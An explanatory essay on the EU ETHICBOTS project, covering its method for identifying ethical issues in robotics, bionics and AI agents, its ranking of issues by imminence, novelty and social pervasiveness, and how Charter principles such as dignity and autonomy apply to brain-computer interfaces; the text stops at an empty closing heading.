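# How the ETHICBOTS project identified and ranked ethical issues in robotics, bionics and AI agents

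## What ETHICBOTS was and how it looked for ethical issues

ETHICBOTS was a European Union project on the ethics of human interaction with robots, bionic devices (machines joined to the body) and software agents. It ran from November 2005 to April 2008. Its name is short for "Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems". Its members developed a procedure for finding "techno-ethical issues", their term for ethical questions that a technology raises. They also proposed ranking these issues by urgency, based on how imminent, novel and socially pervasive each one is.

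### Partners and aims

The University of Naples "Federico II" coordinated the work with nine other institutions, which are listed in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. The Italian partners were the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, the University of Pisa, and the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa. The German partners were the Fraunhofer society, which does applied research, and the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart. The others were the universities of Reading and Middlesex in Britain, the national research centre CNRS in France, and a theological institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Together they were to cover artificial intelligence, robotics, anthropology, moral philosophy, philosophy of science, psychology and cognitive science.

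The grant was a "coordination action", which pays researchers to meet, compare what they know and publish together, but not to do new laboratory work. The project was originally planned to last two years, the length given in *Guest editorial* (Gill and Tamburrini, 2008), an introduction to papers in the journal *AI & Society*. A six-month extension brought the total to thirty months.

In its statement of objectives on CORDIS, ETHICBOTS promised to build a community of researchers alert to ethical questions, create a store of knowledge for specialists and the public, and give European and national institutions advice, including warnings. It also promised to shift attention "from limitation to encouragement" of responsible research. This last aim shaped the method, which looks for the good a technology might do as well as the harm. It also conflicts a little with the promise of warnings, since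 a group that has undertaken to promote a line of research has some reason to judge it leniently.

The same statement already listed the "crucial" ethical issues:

- the preservation of human identity and integrity
- the use of precautionary principles
- economic and social discrimination
- the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems
- responsibility for military uses, including unintended ones
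- the bonds of thought and feeling that people form with machines

The applicants wrote this list before the project had surveyed anything. Capurro (2011), one of the project's philosophers, used the same six headings almost word for word when he looked back on ETHICBOTS in *The Quest for Roboethics*. The headings can therefore hardly have come from the project's procedure. Anything the project found by using it is in the more specific questions about particular machines.

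### Three kinds of integration

The project divided its field into three kinds of integration between people and machines. The first is with software agents, or "softbots", which are programs capable of some autonomous action, reasoning, perception and planning. One example is an agent that monitors people's personal data and acts on what it infers. The second is with autonomous robots that stay outside the body and operate where people live and work, such as a service robot that helps an elderly person at home. The third is bionic integration, which puts a device inside the body, such as an implant that restores a lost ability or adds to a normal one.

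In *Ethics and Robotics*, a paper that grew out of the project's meetings, Capurro (2009) asked one question about each technology. The question about robots was who is responsible when a team of humans and machines produces a result nobody wanted. The question about software agents was how the law should regulate their monitoring and processing of personal data. The question about implants was whether people may use them to enhance their physical and intellectual capacities, or only to repair them.

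The project treated robotics, bionics and AI agents as one subject because all three involve machines that to some degree perceive, learn, reason and decide.

That answer works well for robots and softbots. Capurro reproduces the abstract of a 2006 paper on learning robots by Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who was a Naples member of the project. Marino and Tamburrini start from the limits on what anyone can predict or explain about a machine that learns from experience. If nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do, it is hard to say who should answer for the damage. This difficulty comes from the learning and applies to robots and softbots alike, so they discuss the two together.

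The answer applies less well to privacy and enhancement, because machine learning and reasoning can worsen the problems there but do not create them. A database that cannot learn can still hold enough information about a person to cause serious harm if someone misuses it. An implant that stimulates a nerve on a fixed schedule could still give a healthy person an advantage over others, which would raise the same question of fairness.

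The wording is also a problem. Capurro criticises the "sloppy usage of language" in robotics and AI, where researchers speak of a machine's learning, experience or decisions and so suggest intentions that it may not have. "Perceive", "learn", "reason" and "decide" have the same problem. The qualification "to some degree" makes them looser still, because even a thermostat could be said to perceive the temperature and decide to turn on the heating.

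Capurro was also unsure whether the subject was unified, and asked whether a general ethics for every kind of robot and agent was possible, or even desirable. But the same paper suggests a stronger reason for keeping the three together. Its conclusion treats all three questions as questions about human responsibility: how to assign it when people and machines act jointly, who bears it for systems that collect personal data, and whether an enhanced person, or the supplier of the enhancement, has a special responsibility. On this view, the common element is the person who has to answer for the machine or live with its effects, however intelligent the machine is.

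A practical reason also supports studying the three fields together. Suppose a paralysed person steers a robotic arm through a brain–computer interface, a system that reads brain activity and turns it into commands, and a software agent fills in the details of each movement. Separate inquiries into the arm, the interface and the agent could each miss a fault in how they work together. The project's stated reason therefore justifies looking at the three fields side by side, but it gives much less support to the idea that an answer found in one field will hold in the others.

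### The procedure, step by step

Five of the project's deliverables, the numbered reports that an EU-funded project must submit to the Commission, describe the procedure. The main account is in D5, *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies*, which the University of Paderborn's catalogue lists as Weber, Capurro and colleagues (2008). D5 summarises a method that the project first set out in D2. No public copy of D2 seems to survive, so it is known only through that summary. D5 itself was marked as restricted, and the Paderborn catalogue does not offer its full text. The project's website, which once held the complete documentation, is gone, as Capurro notes in the online introduction to the 2009 volume.

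The work began with a survey of current technology, D1. In *ETHICBOTS*, Tamburrini (2005) set out the plan at the start: survey emerging technologies, choose case studies from the survey, then analyse them to identify the ethical issues. A conference paper by project members, *An approach to an ethically-driven survey* (Christaller, Mock and colleagues, 2006), very probably belongs to this stage. Nobody can survey all of robotics, AI and bionics, so the makers of an "ethically-driven" survey need some idea of which machines matter ethically before they analyse any. The six headings in the project's objectives could have supplied that idea, but a survey guided by expected problems risks finding mostly those problems.

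D2 came next. It set guidelines for the analysis and drew provisional conclusions about a first set of issues.

Mixed teams of engineers and scholars from the humanities and social sciences carried out the search. For a given technology, they asked which values it threatened and which it promoted. Both questions matter because one system can do both. Capurro gives the example of surveillance infrastructure, which may harm privacy but also make new kinds of community possible. Someone who asked only about threats would record the loss of privacy but miss the conflict between privacy and community.

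The answer can also change with the number of people one considers, even if the device stays the same. An implant that enhances its owner seems beneficial when one considers a single buyer who wants it. Capurro asks what happens if only an elite can afford such implants or, in the worst case, if unemployed people must accept them to get certain jobs.

Teams that include both engineers and philosophers have an advantage in identifying ethical issues. Engineers know what a machine can do, which keeps the discussion away from science fiction, and philosophers notice when a technical word has picked up a moral meaning. "Autonomy" is the standard example. In robotics it means roughly that a machine can carry out its task without constant human guidance, while in moral philosophy it concerns a person's capacity to govern their own life. A team that confuses the two may end up debating the rights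 of a machine that only works without constant guidance. Capurro wanted the field to learn from bioethics on this point and avoid abstract debates about whether robots have agency or intentions, unless those debates help people contest how robots are developed and used.

Capurro also wanted technoethics to support democratic argument and involve citizens in making technology, and asked for whom, and by whom, robots are developed. But the ten partners were universities, research bodies and specialist institutes, with no patients' association, trade union or organisation of older people among them. Outsiders may have raised these groups' concerns in the project's open discussions, which included a two-day workshop in Naples in October 2006. *Workshop of the ETHICBOTS project* (Gill and Tamburrini, 2007) reports on that event. Still, it was mostly researchers who decided which values were at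 stake, and a care-home resident might have drawn up a different list.

The project then turned to existing law and professional codes in D4. Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues reported part of this research in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008). They found few rules that dealt explicitly with robots but a vast number that might apply to them, sometimes only by analogy. Checking the rules can show that existing law already covers an issue that seemed new. It can also raise questions that the teams had missed. For example, European machinery rules required makers to build physical safety into a machine's design, and Nagenborg and colleagues asked whether makers should have to build in privacy protection too.

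D5 tested the method on case studies, and D6 turned the results into advice for policymakers. D6 is catalogued as *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008), with a subtitle that refers to the "convergence" of robotics with bionic and software agent technologies. The overlap between the fields seems to have become part of the subject by the end of the project.

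### Why the order of the steps is partly a fiction

The procedure started with technologies and ended with recommendations, but the researchers went back and revised their earlier conclusions based on what they found in later steps.

The question of responsibility for learning robots illustrates how such a revision could go. A team might first record a gap in responsibility, reasoning that perhaps nobody is to blame for what a robot does if its maker cannot foresee what it will learn to do. The review of regulations casts doubt on that conclusion, because product liability law already covers robots in general. The team would then rewrite the issue more narrowly, asking how to divide responsibility between the robot's maker and its keeper and what evidence would settle a dispute. A case study might change the issue again, for instance by showing that in a hospital the person operating the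 robot is neither its maker nor its keeper.

This is why D5 calls its account a "rational reconstruction", a term from the philosophy of science for retelling an inquiry in the order that makes its reasoning clearest, even if events happened in a different order. The surviving dates fit that description. The Naples workshop had "Concepts and Policies" in its title in autumn 2006, well over a year before the project finished its policy recommendations, so the members were evidently discussing policy long before they reached the step that the reconstruction assigns to it.

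D5 is open about presenting a reconstruction, which is easier for other people to use than a diary would be. But a reconstruction also makes the method harder to judge. The tidy sequence explains how a conclusion can be justified, but not which case study overturned which early verdict, or how often that happened. Readers would need those facts to know whether the feedback made much difference. The procedure also needs a stopping point, because every step can reopen the earlier ones. A funded project will stop when its grant ends, whether or not the conclusions have settled.

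### Ethics as a methodology

The circular procedure rests on the view in D5 that ethics is itself a methodology, a way of proceeding when the traditional answers fail. People usually rely on custom, law and professional habit. A hospital, for example, has rules about who may see a patient's records and who answers for a surgeon's mistake. When a machine fits none of those rules, ethics means asking what the rules were for and whether that purpose can still be met in the new setting. It would therefore be odd to expect a finished list of principles at the start, and if later work overturned a provisional verdict in D2, that would be a sign that the method was working.

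D5 holds that answers to ethical questions are always open to revision and that each new technology may unsettle them. It denies that this is relativism, the view that any answer is as good as any other. The denial is reasonable as far as it goes, because someone can revise a conclusion in light of a new fact or a better argument and still think some conclusions are better than others. Engineers, for example, revise their designs all the time without supposing that all designs are equally safe.

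Revising ethical rules requires a standard, and the project's main reference for values was the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Nagenborg and colleagues cite the Charter's preamble, which calls dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity "indivisible, universal values", and they rank human dignity first. If those values stay fixed while the rules based on them change, the charge of relativism fails. But ethics is then no longer only a methodology, because it starts from substantive commitments that someone could reject.

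Capurro's paper shows how real that possibility is. In it, Capurro calls human dignity a "hallmark above and beyond our own desire", a strongly anti-relativist position, and ends by observing that cultures differ in their views of autonomy and human dignity, which is compatible with that position. The Charter was a natural basis for a European project advising European institutions, and the project's members could largely set aside the disagreement between cultures. Someone who wanted to use the same procedure in Japan or the United States would first have to decide what to use instead of the Charter.

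## Ranking issues by imminence, novelty and social pervasiveness

Asking which values each technology threatens and promotes soon raises more questions than a team can study. ETHICBOTS proposed to triage them, borrowing a term from emergency medicine for sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment.

### What the criteria mean

The names of the three criteria for urgency come from the project. Any formal definitions were probably in D2, so the following ones are a reconstruction from the plain meaning of the words and from related papers:

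- Imminence is how soon a technology, and so the issue it raises, is likely to arrive.
- Novelty is how far an issue is new, so that existing rules and answers may not fit it.
- Social pervasiveness is how widely a technology and its effects are likely to spread through society.

In *Emerging ethical issues in neuroscience* (2002), the neuroscientist Farah had already used novelty and imminence to prioritize the ethical problems of brain research. Farah put three issues at the top: drugs that improve the minds of healthy people, court-ordered treatment that acts on an offender's brain, and scans that reveal private traits or states of mind. The remaining issues were either familiar or likely to arise only in the distant future.

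The table rates four of the issues Farah discussed, as they stood in 2002. The ratings are illustrative, and Farah did not use pervasiveness as a criterion.

| Issue | Imminence | Novelty | Social pervasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do when a research volunteer's brain scan shows an unexpected abnormality | High | Low | Low |
| Whether courts may order drugs that change an offender's behaviour | High | High | Low |
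| Whether healthy students may take stimulants to work better | High | Medium | High |
| What rights people with computer-augmented brains would have | Low | High | Unknown |

Researchers already faced the problem of the abnormal scan, but Farah noted that bioethics had principles and precedents for such questions. Novelty counts because people working on an old problem, though it may still be hard, do not have to start from nothing. The rights of people with augmented brains would be a very new question, but Farah thought it probably did not deserve serious attention yet, given the state of the technology.

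Pervasiveness matters because some harms appear only when many people use a technology. If most of a class takes stimulants before an exam, for example, the standard of normal performance rises and students who abstain fall behind. Farah describes this as a form of indirect coercion.

### Why near issues come first

Tamburrini, the project's coordinator, made imminence central in *Brain to Computer Communication* (2009), a paper on brain–computer interfaces that cites both Farah and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. Set out in steps, the argument for imminence is:

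1. People have only so much time and attention for ethical questions.
2. To analyse an issue well, they need facts about how a system works and how people use it.
3. Speculative scenarios about distant technologies supply few such facts.
4. People should therefore deal with near issues first.

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) called ethical concern a scarce resource and objected to using it on "incredible futures". Nordmann mainly criticized reasoning that starts with a possibility and ends by treating it as a fact. For example, someone might say that if machines become more intelligent they will act more independently, and conclude that lawmakers need to change the criminal code to hold machines responsible. By then the person has dropped the "if" and is treating a guess about the future as a reason to act now.

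Nordmann also gives the example of brain–computer interfaces. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, these systems could process 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, a few years later. The drafters added that at a similar rate of progress the interfaces might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that paralysed patients were operating a spelling device by concentrating hard, and that no existing trend led from there to speech-like communication of thought. An ethicist who accepted the extrapolation would therefore be assessing a machine that nobody could yet describe.

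This is good advice against hype, but it supports a slightly different criterion from imminence, namely the strength of the evidence. Nordmann objects to futures that lack evidence, and distant futures sometimes have it. Nordmann's own counterexample is climate change, which people took seriously because they were first convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible. Ranking by date alone would put a flood expected in several decades below a gadget due next year. Imminence is therefore best seen as a rough proxy for how much people know about an issue.

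It can also be hard to tell what is imminent. Farah admitted that scientists had a poor record of predicting their own progress. Gene therapy had seemed imminent ten or fifteen years earlier but had still not fulfilled its promise, while the cloning of mammals came as a surprise. Nordmann's judgement was fallible too. *If and Then* criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence is making a big assumption. Nordmann took this as an attempt to turn uncertainty into a reason for concern. Bostrom's remark now looks like ordinary caution, with more than twenty years still to go.

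Other philosophers have defended speculation. Roache (2008) replied in *Ethics, speculation, and values* that avoiding scenarios judged too speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can reveal values people would otherwise overlook.

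Nordmann accepts part of this, since philosophers can learn from an improbable scenario without believing it. They can ask how immortality would affect the value of a life, for example, without expecting anyone to achieve it. People can consider that question without technical facts, but they need many to write a rule about who pays for a faulty implant. The argument for imminence is therefore strongest for practical matters such as liability, and weakest when people are trying to work out what they value.

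### Triage applied to brain–computer interfaces

Tamburrini's paper on brain–computer interfaces is probably the clearest published example of the triage in use, though D5 also has a chapter on the technology. The paper sorts issues by imminence and pervasiveness, and brain–computer interfaces ranked high on both. Researchers had already built a spelling device for paralysed people and a wheelchair that users steered by brain activity. They were also exploring uses outside medicine, including education, entertainment, security and the monitoring of people at work.

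The triage kept questions about autonomy and responsibility that arise from how these systems work. The user must learn to produce brain signals that the software can tell apart, and the software must learn to classify that user's signals, though it sometimes misclassifies them. The user and the software also share control. For example, a wheelchair user might decide to turn left while the chair's sensors and software work out how to avoid the door frame.

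If the chair then hits someone, the user may have given the wrong command, the software may have misread the right one, or the chair may have carried it out badly. The demand for facts about real systems is clearly justified here, because a court could not decide who was responsible without knowing how that particular chair divides the work between user and machine.

Tamburrini also kept two issues about personhood and called them novel, although novelty was not one of the paper's stated criteria. One is the "sub-personal" use of human beings, which means using someone's brain activity without involving that person's beliefs or intentions. An example would be an image-search system in which a computer picks out pictures by the viewer's brain response, so that the viewer serves as a component of the machine.

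The other issue is whether therapy with an interface could protect the personal identity of patients with severe motor disabilities. This depends on "motor theories of thinking", which tie thought to the brain's systems for controlling movement. If these theories are right, patients who can no longer move may also risk losing some capacity for thought, and practice with an interface might help prevent this. Sorting by imminence removes only speculation about machines, so it does not exclude speculative claims about the mind like this one.

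Tamburrini set aside the identity, rights and responsibilities of cyborgs, along with most of the debate on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. As an example of that literature, the paper cites an article by Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, one of the project's own partners. Nordmann lists Warwick's work on connecting nervous systems among technologies that already existed. Cyborgs in a modest sense were therefore already real, though the kind that might need new rights remained distant. When an issue is partly imminent, its rank depends on how someone words it.

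The paper also leaves out devices that feed outside signals into the brain. This was a choice of scope and had little to do with urgency. Nordmann had singled out a related technology, deep-brain stimulation, as needing ethicists' immediate attention because doctors were already using it to change patients' movements and moods.

### Conflicting scores, severe harms and slow remedies

The project is not known to have weighted the criteria, set a threshold for urgency or made a rule for conflicting scores. Without these, two people can agree on every rating and still rank the issues differently. Court-ordered drugs rank above students' stimulants in the table under Farah's criteria of novelty and imminence. The stimulants come first under Tamburrini's criteria of imminence and pervasiveness, because far more people take them. Someone who uses all three criteria has to decide whether novelty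 or pervasiveness counts for more.

Adding up scores does not solve the problem, because an imminent issue and a distant one can get the same total. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, court-ordered drugs score 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The rights of people with augmented brains score 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 if someone guesses that augmentation will become very common. Multiplying the scores also gives a tie, at 9. But several American states already had laws that allowed or required sex offenders to take a drug that lowers testosterone, while augmented brains were still largely science fiction.

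A more serious gap is that none of the criteria measures how bad a harm would be. Triage nurses consider how badly each patient is hurt, but under these criteria a trivial issue can rank high if it is imminent, new and widespread. A software agent that made millions of office emails slightly ruder, for example, would score well on all three. Court-ordered drugs would score low on pervasiveness because they affect few people, but Farah thought they touched the freedom to think one's own thoughts and have one's own personality.

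Ranking by date of arrival also leaves out how long preparation takes. Suppose one technology is two years away, and a professional body can write guidance for it in six months. Another is twelve years away, but governments will need fifteen years to negotiate a treaty on it. The professional body can wait eighteen months before starting, while the governments are already three years late. A better measure of urgency would subtract preparation time from the time left before the technology arrives.

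The best defence of the scheme is that triage only orders issues for discussion and does not measure risk. Farah said that familiar and distant issues deserved continued attention too. On this view, leaving out severity is less strange. A new problem needs analysis, whereas a grave but familiar one may have more need of money or law enforcement.

But this defence fits badly with the argument from scarce attention. If attention is so scarce that discussing distant issues wastes it, people may never reach the bottom of the list. ETHICBOTS also wrote recommendations for policymakers, who could easily mistake an order of discussion for an order of importance.

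### How later schemes differ

ETICA, an EU project on emerging information and communication technologies that ran from 2009 to 2011, produced an actual ranking. In *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*, Stahl describes how ETICA's researchers searched policy and research documents for technologies likely to matter within 10 to 15 years. They narrowed more than a hundred candidates to eleven and assessed these from the perspectives of law, ethics, gender and technology assessment.

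After an expert workshop, some of the eleven technologies were merged, and the resulting list was ranked in seven places. Ambient intelligence (computers built into everyday surroundings) came first. Robotics, grouped with artificial intelligence and computers that respond to emotions, came fourth, and quantum computing came last.

ETICA's horizon of 10 to 15 years is more explicit than "imminent" and leaves more time to prepare. The researchers chose it because technologies in wide use by then would already be in early research. But ETICA also had trouble ranking issues by severity. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* gives such a ranking as the goal, while Stahl lists the criteria as how likely a technology is to come into existence and to raise ethical debate, which it can do without causing much harm.

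Capurro and Nagenborg, who carried out ETICA's ethical evaluation, judged robotics, brain-linked electronics and the close joining of humans and machines very likely to raise ethical issues, because all three might affect human dignity. The final ranking put them only fourth and fifth, so the way the project combined its assessments affected the order. Its researchers also doubted that cloud computing would become pervasive and ranked it sixth. Cloud computing has since become ordinary infrastructure, which suggests that pervasiveness is no easier to forecast than imminence.

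Unlike the ETHICBOTS ranking, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes severity into account. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an unlikely disaster can count for more than a frequent nuisance. Novelty is not part of the definition. That makes sense for a law meant to prevent harm, because an injury is just as serious when a familiar kind of machine causes it.

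The TechEthos Anticipatory Ethics Model does not rank issues by urgency. In *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025) built it from existing methods and an EU project on neurotechnology, climate engineering and extended reality. Its users describe a technology, identify the values at stake, assess its likely effects and write scenarios of alternative futures, in whatever order suits the case. They can also start from a future they want and work back to the steps it would require, which helps with distant problems that need early preparation.

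The model's users also compare the risks of a technology with the risks of not using it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest, for example, that failing to remove carbon dioxide from the air could do more harm than removing it. The scenarios invite some of the speculation that Nordmann wanted to limit, and the model gives users with little time no guidance on which issue to address first. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the model in industry, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions than simple triage.

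## The ethical principles and what happens when they conflict

To decide how to resolve urgent issues, ETHICBOTS combined two kinds of analysis, which it called applied ethics and socio-ethics, and judged technologies by principles such as dignity, autonomy and privacy.

### Applied ethics and socio-ethics

Applied ethics, in the project's sense, starts from the individual. The analyst asks whether a device respects the rights of a person who will use it or be affected by it, using human rights law and the EU Charter as the standard. Capurro observes that the project's questions about responsibility, personal data and enhancement all immediately affect individuals. People traditionally hold individuals responsible, privacy protects an individual's ability to live autonomously, and an enhancement benefits the person who has it.

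Socio-ethics starts from society and involves questioning the design itself. Engineers have to imagine the user of the machine they are building, which means making assumptions about work, gender, age and the good life. A socio-ethical analysis examines what those assumptions are, whom they exclude and whether users had a say. Capurro even questions the claim that "we" desire robots, asking whether "we" means everyone or mainly a masculine engineering culture.

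Suppose a paralysed person writes at home with a spelling device that reads brain signals through a cap of electrodes. An applied ethics analysis would cover whether the person understood the risks and who can see the recordings. A socio-ethical analysis would also cover who puts the cap on every morning. If the designers assumed that a relative would do it, the device depends on unpaid work, which in many families falls to a wife or daughter. That matters even if the device violates nobody's rights, and an analyst working only from a list of rights could easily miss it.

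Socio-ethics used alone has the opposite weakness, because it can overlook a wrong done to one person. A device might help most patients and save a health service money, but if the hospital pressured one patient into accepting it, the benefit to everyone else does not make up for that patient's lack of free consent.

There is good reason to use both the individual's perspective and the community's, but they will sometimes lead to different judgments about the same device, such as an enhancing implant that only an elite can afford. Capurro asks how to resolve these conflicts and leaves the question open.

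### The principles and the Charter

D5 names eight principles. The table gives their ordinary meanings in ethics and the closest provisions of the Charter. Capurro cites Articles 1, 3, 6, 8, 25 and 26 but doesn't match them to principles. Nagenborg and colleagues connect Article 7 with privacy. The other matches are based on the Charter's wording (European Union, 2016).

| Principle | Ordinary meaning | Closest Charter provision |
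|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Every person has a worth that forbids others to treat them merely as a means | Article 1 |
| Autonomy | People can make their own decisions and act on them | No article by that name; Article 3 requires consent in medicine, and Articles 25 and 26 mention independence |
| Responsibility | Someone answers for an action and its effects | No article; the preamble mentions responsibilities to others |
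| Privacy | People control who observes them and who uses information about them | Articles 7 and 8 |
| Liberty | Nobody confines or coerces a person without good reason | Article 6 |
| Fairness | Irrelevant differences between people do not decide who gains and who loses | Article 21, on discrimination |
| Justice | Institutions share out benefits and burdens, and put wrongs right, in ways they can defend to everyone | Titles on equality, solidarity and justice |
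| Personal identity | Someone remains the same person over time | No article; Article 3 protects mental integrity |

The Charter is a poor fit in places. Autonomy and responsibility are central to brain–computer interfaces, but neither has its own article. Article 6, on the right to liberty, has the same meaning as a provision of the European Convention on Human Rights that deals with arrest and detention, so applying it to a wheelchair that rejects a command would be a stretch, despite its general wording. The Charter's title on justice covers courts and criminal trials, but not who can afford an implant.

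The official explanations in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52* classify Articles 25 and 26, on older people and people with disabilities, as "principles", which are weaker than rights. Courts can use principles when they interpret or review legislation, but nobody can rely on them directly to demand action from the authorities. Although these two articles seem the most useful to someone who is paralysed, that person could not use Article 26 alone to claim a brain–computer interface.

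None of the Charter was legally binding when the project ended in April 2008. The EU's institutions had proclaimed it in December 2000, and the European Union (2007) proclaimed an adapted version. This version took effect with the Treaty of Lisbon on 1 December 2009, and the European Commission now describes it as binding primary law with the same value as the EU's founding treaties. The project therefore chose the Charter as a statement of shared European values before anyone was legally required to follow it. The Charter already had some influence on research, however. Nagenborg and colleagues note that more than 70 institutions from 18 countries had signed a separate charter for researchers, which committed them to respecting the same fundamental rights.

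The Charter is still addressed to EU institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. It affects a company that designs implants mainly through legislation, such as data protection rules.

### Brain–computer interfaces, principle by principle

D5's chapter on brain–computer interfaces shows how one device can both support and threaten autonomy. Someone who cannot move or speak depends on other people for almost everything. An interface that moves a robotic arm or spells out words greatly increases that person's autonomy by letting them act on their own decisions again. But it also puts a robotic controller between the decision and the movement, in place of nerves and muscles.

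How much of the movement the controller determines depends on the design. Some systems record the activity of many neurons as a list of numbers, one for each cell, and convert it into a second list that describes the movement of the arm, so the user's brain activity shapes the movement in some detail. Other systems only recognise which of a few standard movements the user intends, such as a pinch with all five fingers. A user who wants to lift a glass selects the grip, and the controller determines how to perform it.

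A user can hand over these details without losing autonomy. Healthy people do not consciously direct each muscle in their hands, and a passenger who leaves the route to a taxi driver has still chosen where to go. Autonomy depends on whether the result matches the user's intention, whether the user can stop or correct it, and whether the user understood and accepted this division of work. A controller that blocks a movement the user has decided on, or makes one the user never wanted, limits autonomy. An analyst can find out whether a controller does this only by studying the particular device, not from a philosophical definition of autonomy.

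The problem is more serious with newer interfaces that turn attempted speech into words. Many use a language model to predict likely words, so the software contributes part of the sentence. A wrong word may lead listeners to believe that the patient holds an opinion that came from the machine, and this error may be harder to notice than a robotic hand dropping a glass because it used the wrong grip.

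Devices that send signals into the brain could influence what their user chooses to do, whereas the controller of a robotic arm only helps to carry out a decision. Researchers have used such devices to steer rats by remote control through places the animals would normally avoid, including brightly lit open areas.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the user and the controller share an action. Nagenborg and colleagues proposed that when a learning robot causes damage, its keeper should have to prove their innocence, for example by showing that they followed the manufacturer's instructions. The manufacturer would then be responsible. The proposal gives victims someone to claim compensation from, but it could be harsh on a paralysed person who is the keeper of a robotic arm, because the best evidence of what they intended is a brain signal that only the device recorded.

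They also suggested fitting robots with a "black box", which a self-regulatory body set up by developers and producers could examine after an accident. For an interface, this would help show whether the user gave a wrong command or the interface misread it. But the box would also hold a record of the user's brain activity. Article 8 of the Charter requires fair processing of personal data for specified purposes, with consent or another lawful basis, and gives people access to their data. It would limit the use of such a record but not prohibit it. According to CORDIS, the later TechEthos project still listed free will, autonomy and the privacy of sensitive data among the issues that such technologies raise.

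Liberty, fairness and justice depend more on how people use an interface than on how it works. An employer who required staff to wear a headset that monitored their attention would restrict their liberty, even if the same headset helped a patient at home. A service that people could control only through such an interface would unfairly exclude those who cannot produce signals that the software can classify. The cost of the devices makes access to them a question of justice.

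Personal identity is distinct from personality. If someone becomes more impulsive after treatment with a brain implant, their personality has changed, but they still own the same house and owe the same debts. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. John Locke thought it was memory, though people forget much of their lives without becoming someone else, and later versions of his view rely on a broader psychological continuity. A device that only reads brain signals to steer a wheelchair does not change memory or character, so on these views it poses little threat to identity.

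Personality changes are the more practical worry, particularly with devices that stimulate the brain. They also complicate consent. If a cautious patient agrees to an implant, becomes reckless and then refuses to have the settings changed, the doctor has to decide whether the patient's earlier or later wishes express their autonomy. Some changes in how people see themselves are harmless. Kevin Warwick, for example, reported that an identification chip in his arm quickly came to feel like part of his body.

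### What existing rules can settle

D5 relies on existing regulations when it is hard to choose the highest value. Nagenborg and colleagues reviewed those regulations, and their clearest example of a ranking comes from Germany. In February 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people. The court held that shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of innocent passengers by treating them as objects, as a means to save others. Nagenborg and colleagues infer that no law may set a general rule that a machine should sacrifice a few people to save many.

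European law gives dignity the same special status. According to the official explanations in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1*, authorities must respect dignity even when they restrict another right. Eurac Research, an institute in Italy, describes it as absolute. In principle, therefore, dignity takes priority over anything that conflicts with it.

People on both sides of a dispute can appeal to dignity. D5 discusses the European Group on Ethics' *Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body* (2005), an opinion for the European Commission. The group observed that some people might see implants as a threat to dignity, while others might see them as promoting it by restoring lost abilities. According to CORDIS's *ICT implants a potential threat to human dignity, says ethics group*, the group warned about non-medical implants, which others could use for surveillance or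 manipulation. Distinguishing medical from non-medical implants helps with clear cases, but many interfaces have both uses.

Agius (2012), in *Human Dignity in European Public Policy on Biotechnology*, argues that dignity has been a real restraint on European regulation. Agius, who belonged to the European Group on Ethics, concedes that nobody can claim the Commission took its decisions because the group recommended them. Still, dignity can support firm prohibitions, such as the bans on slavery and reproductive cloning in the Charter's title on dignity. It is much less help in deciding how far a controller should correct a user's movements.

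Most of the other rules that Nagenborg and colleagues reviewed leave the choice between values open:

- German patients sued over a surgical robot called Robodoc after learning that the operation was riskier than they had known. The Federal Court of Justice finally rejected their claim for compensation in 2006 but pointed to a lack of information. A duty to inform lets patients decide whether to take a risk, but it does not settle whether a hospital should offer the operation.
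- European rules on medical devices applied to products intended for medical purposes. A company could avoid the cost of meeting them by using a machine developed for another purpose, even if it suited patients less well.
- National laws differ. A surgeon could control a robot in another country, where the law allows an operation that both the surgeon's and the patient's home countries forbid. Someone who turns to the law for an answer then has to choose which country's law to follow.

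Article 52 of the Charter comes closest to a procedure for resolving conflicts between rights. Any restriction on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary and proportionate, and either serve a genuine public interest or protect other people's rights. Suppose a government wants every brain-controlled wheelchair to override commands that would take it into traffic. If a warning sound would prevent as many accidents, the override is unnecessary. If users cannot react to a warning in time, the override may be justified, but keeping the chair permanently indoors would go too far.

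These questions are more useful than a bare list of values, but people still have to judge what is proportionate. *Preserving the Essence of Fundamental Rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* (Scarcello, 2020) describes an approach in which authorities may limit the outer part of a right for the sake of a competing one, but never its core. This protects the core firmly, but people must still decide where it ends.

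Turning to regulations at this point is also somewhat circular, because D5 presents ethics as what people need when their usual rules fail. The analysts would hardly need the method if existing rules resolved the conflict, so consulting those rules again cannot settle it. Existing law is more useful as evidence of how lawmakers have handled similar problems. For instance, Nagenborg and colleagues compare robots with dogs, because German law makes keepers who fail to supervise a dog responsible for road accidents it causes indirectly.

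Nagenborg and colleagues also asked whether existing law restricted development too much. They proposed "meta-regulation", a fixed legal framework within which a self-regulating body of developers and producers would decide what responsible development requires. This arrangement could adapt to new machines faster than legislation. But an analyst applying socio-ethics should question it, because it would let people with a commercial interest in the result choose between values.

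### Many values and no decision rule

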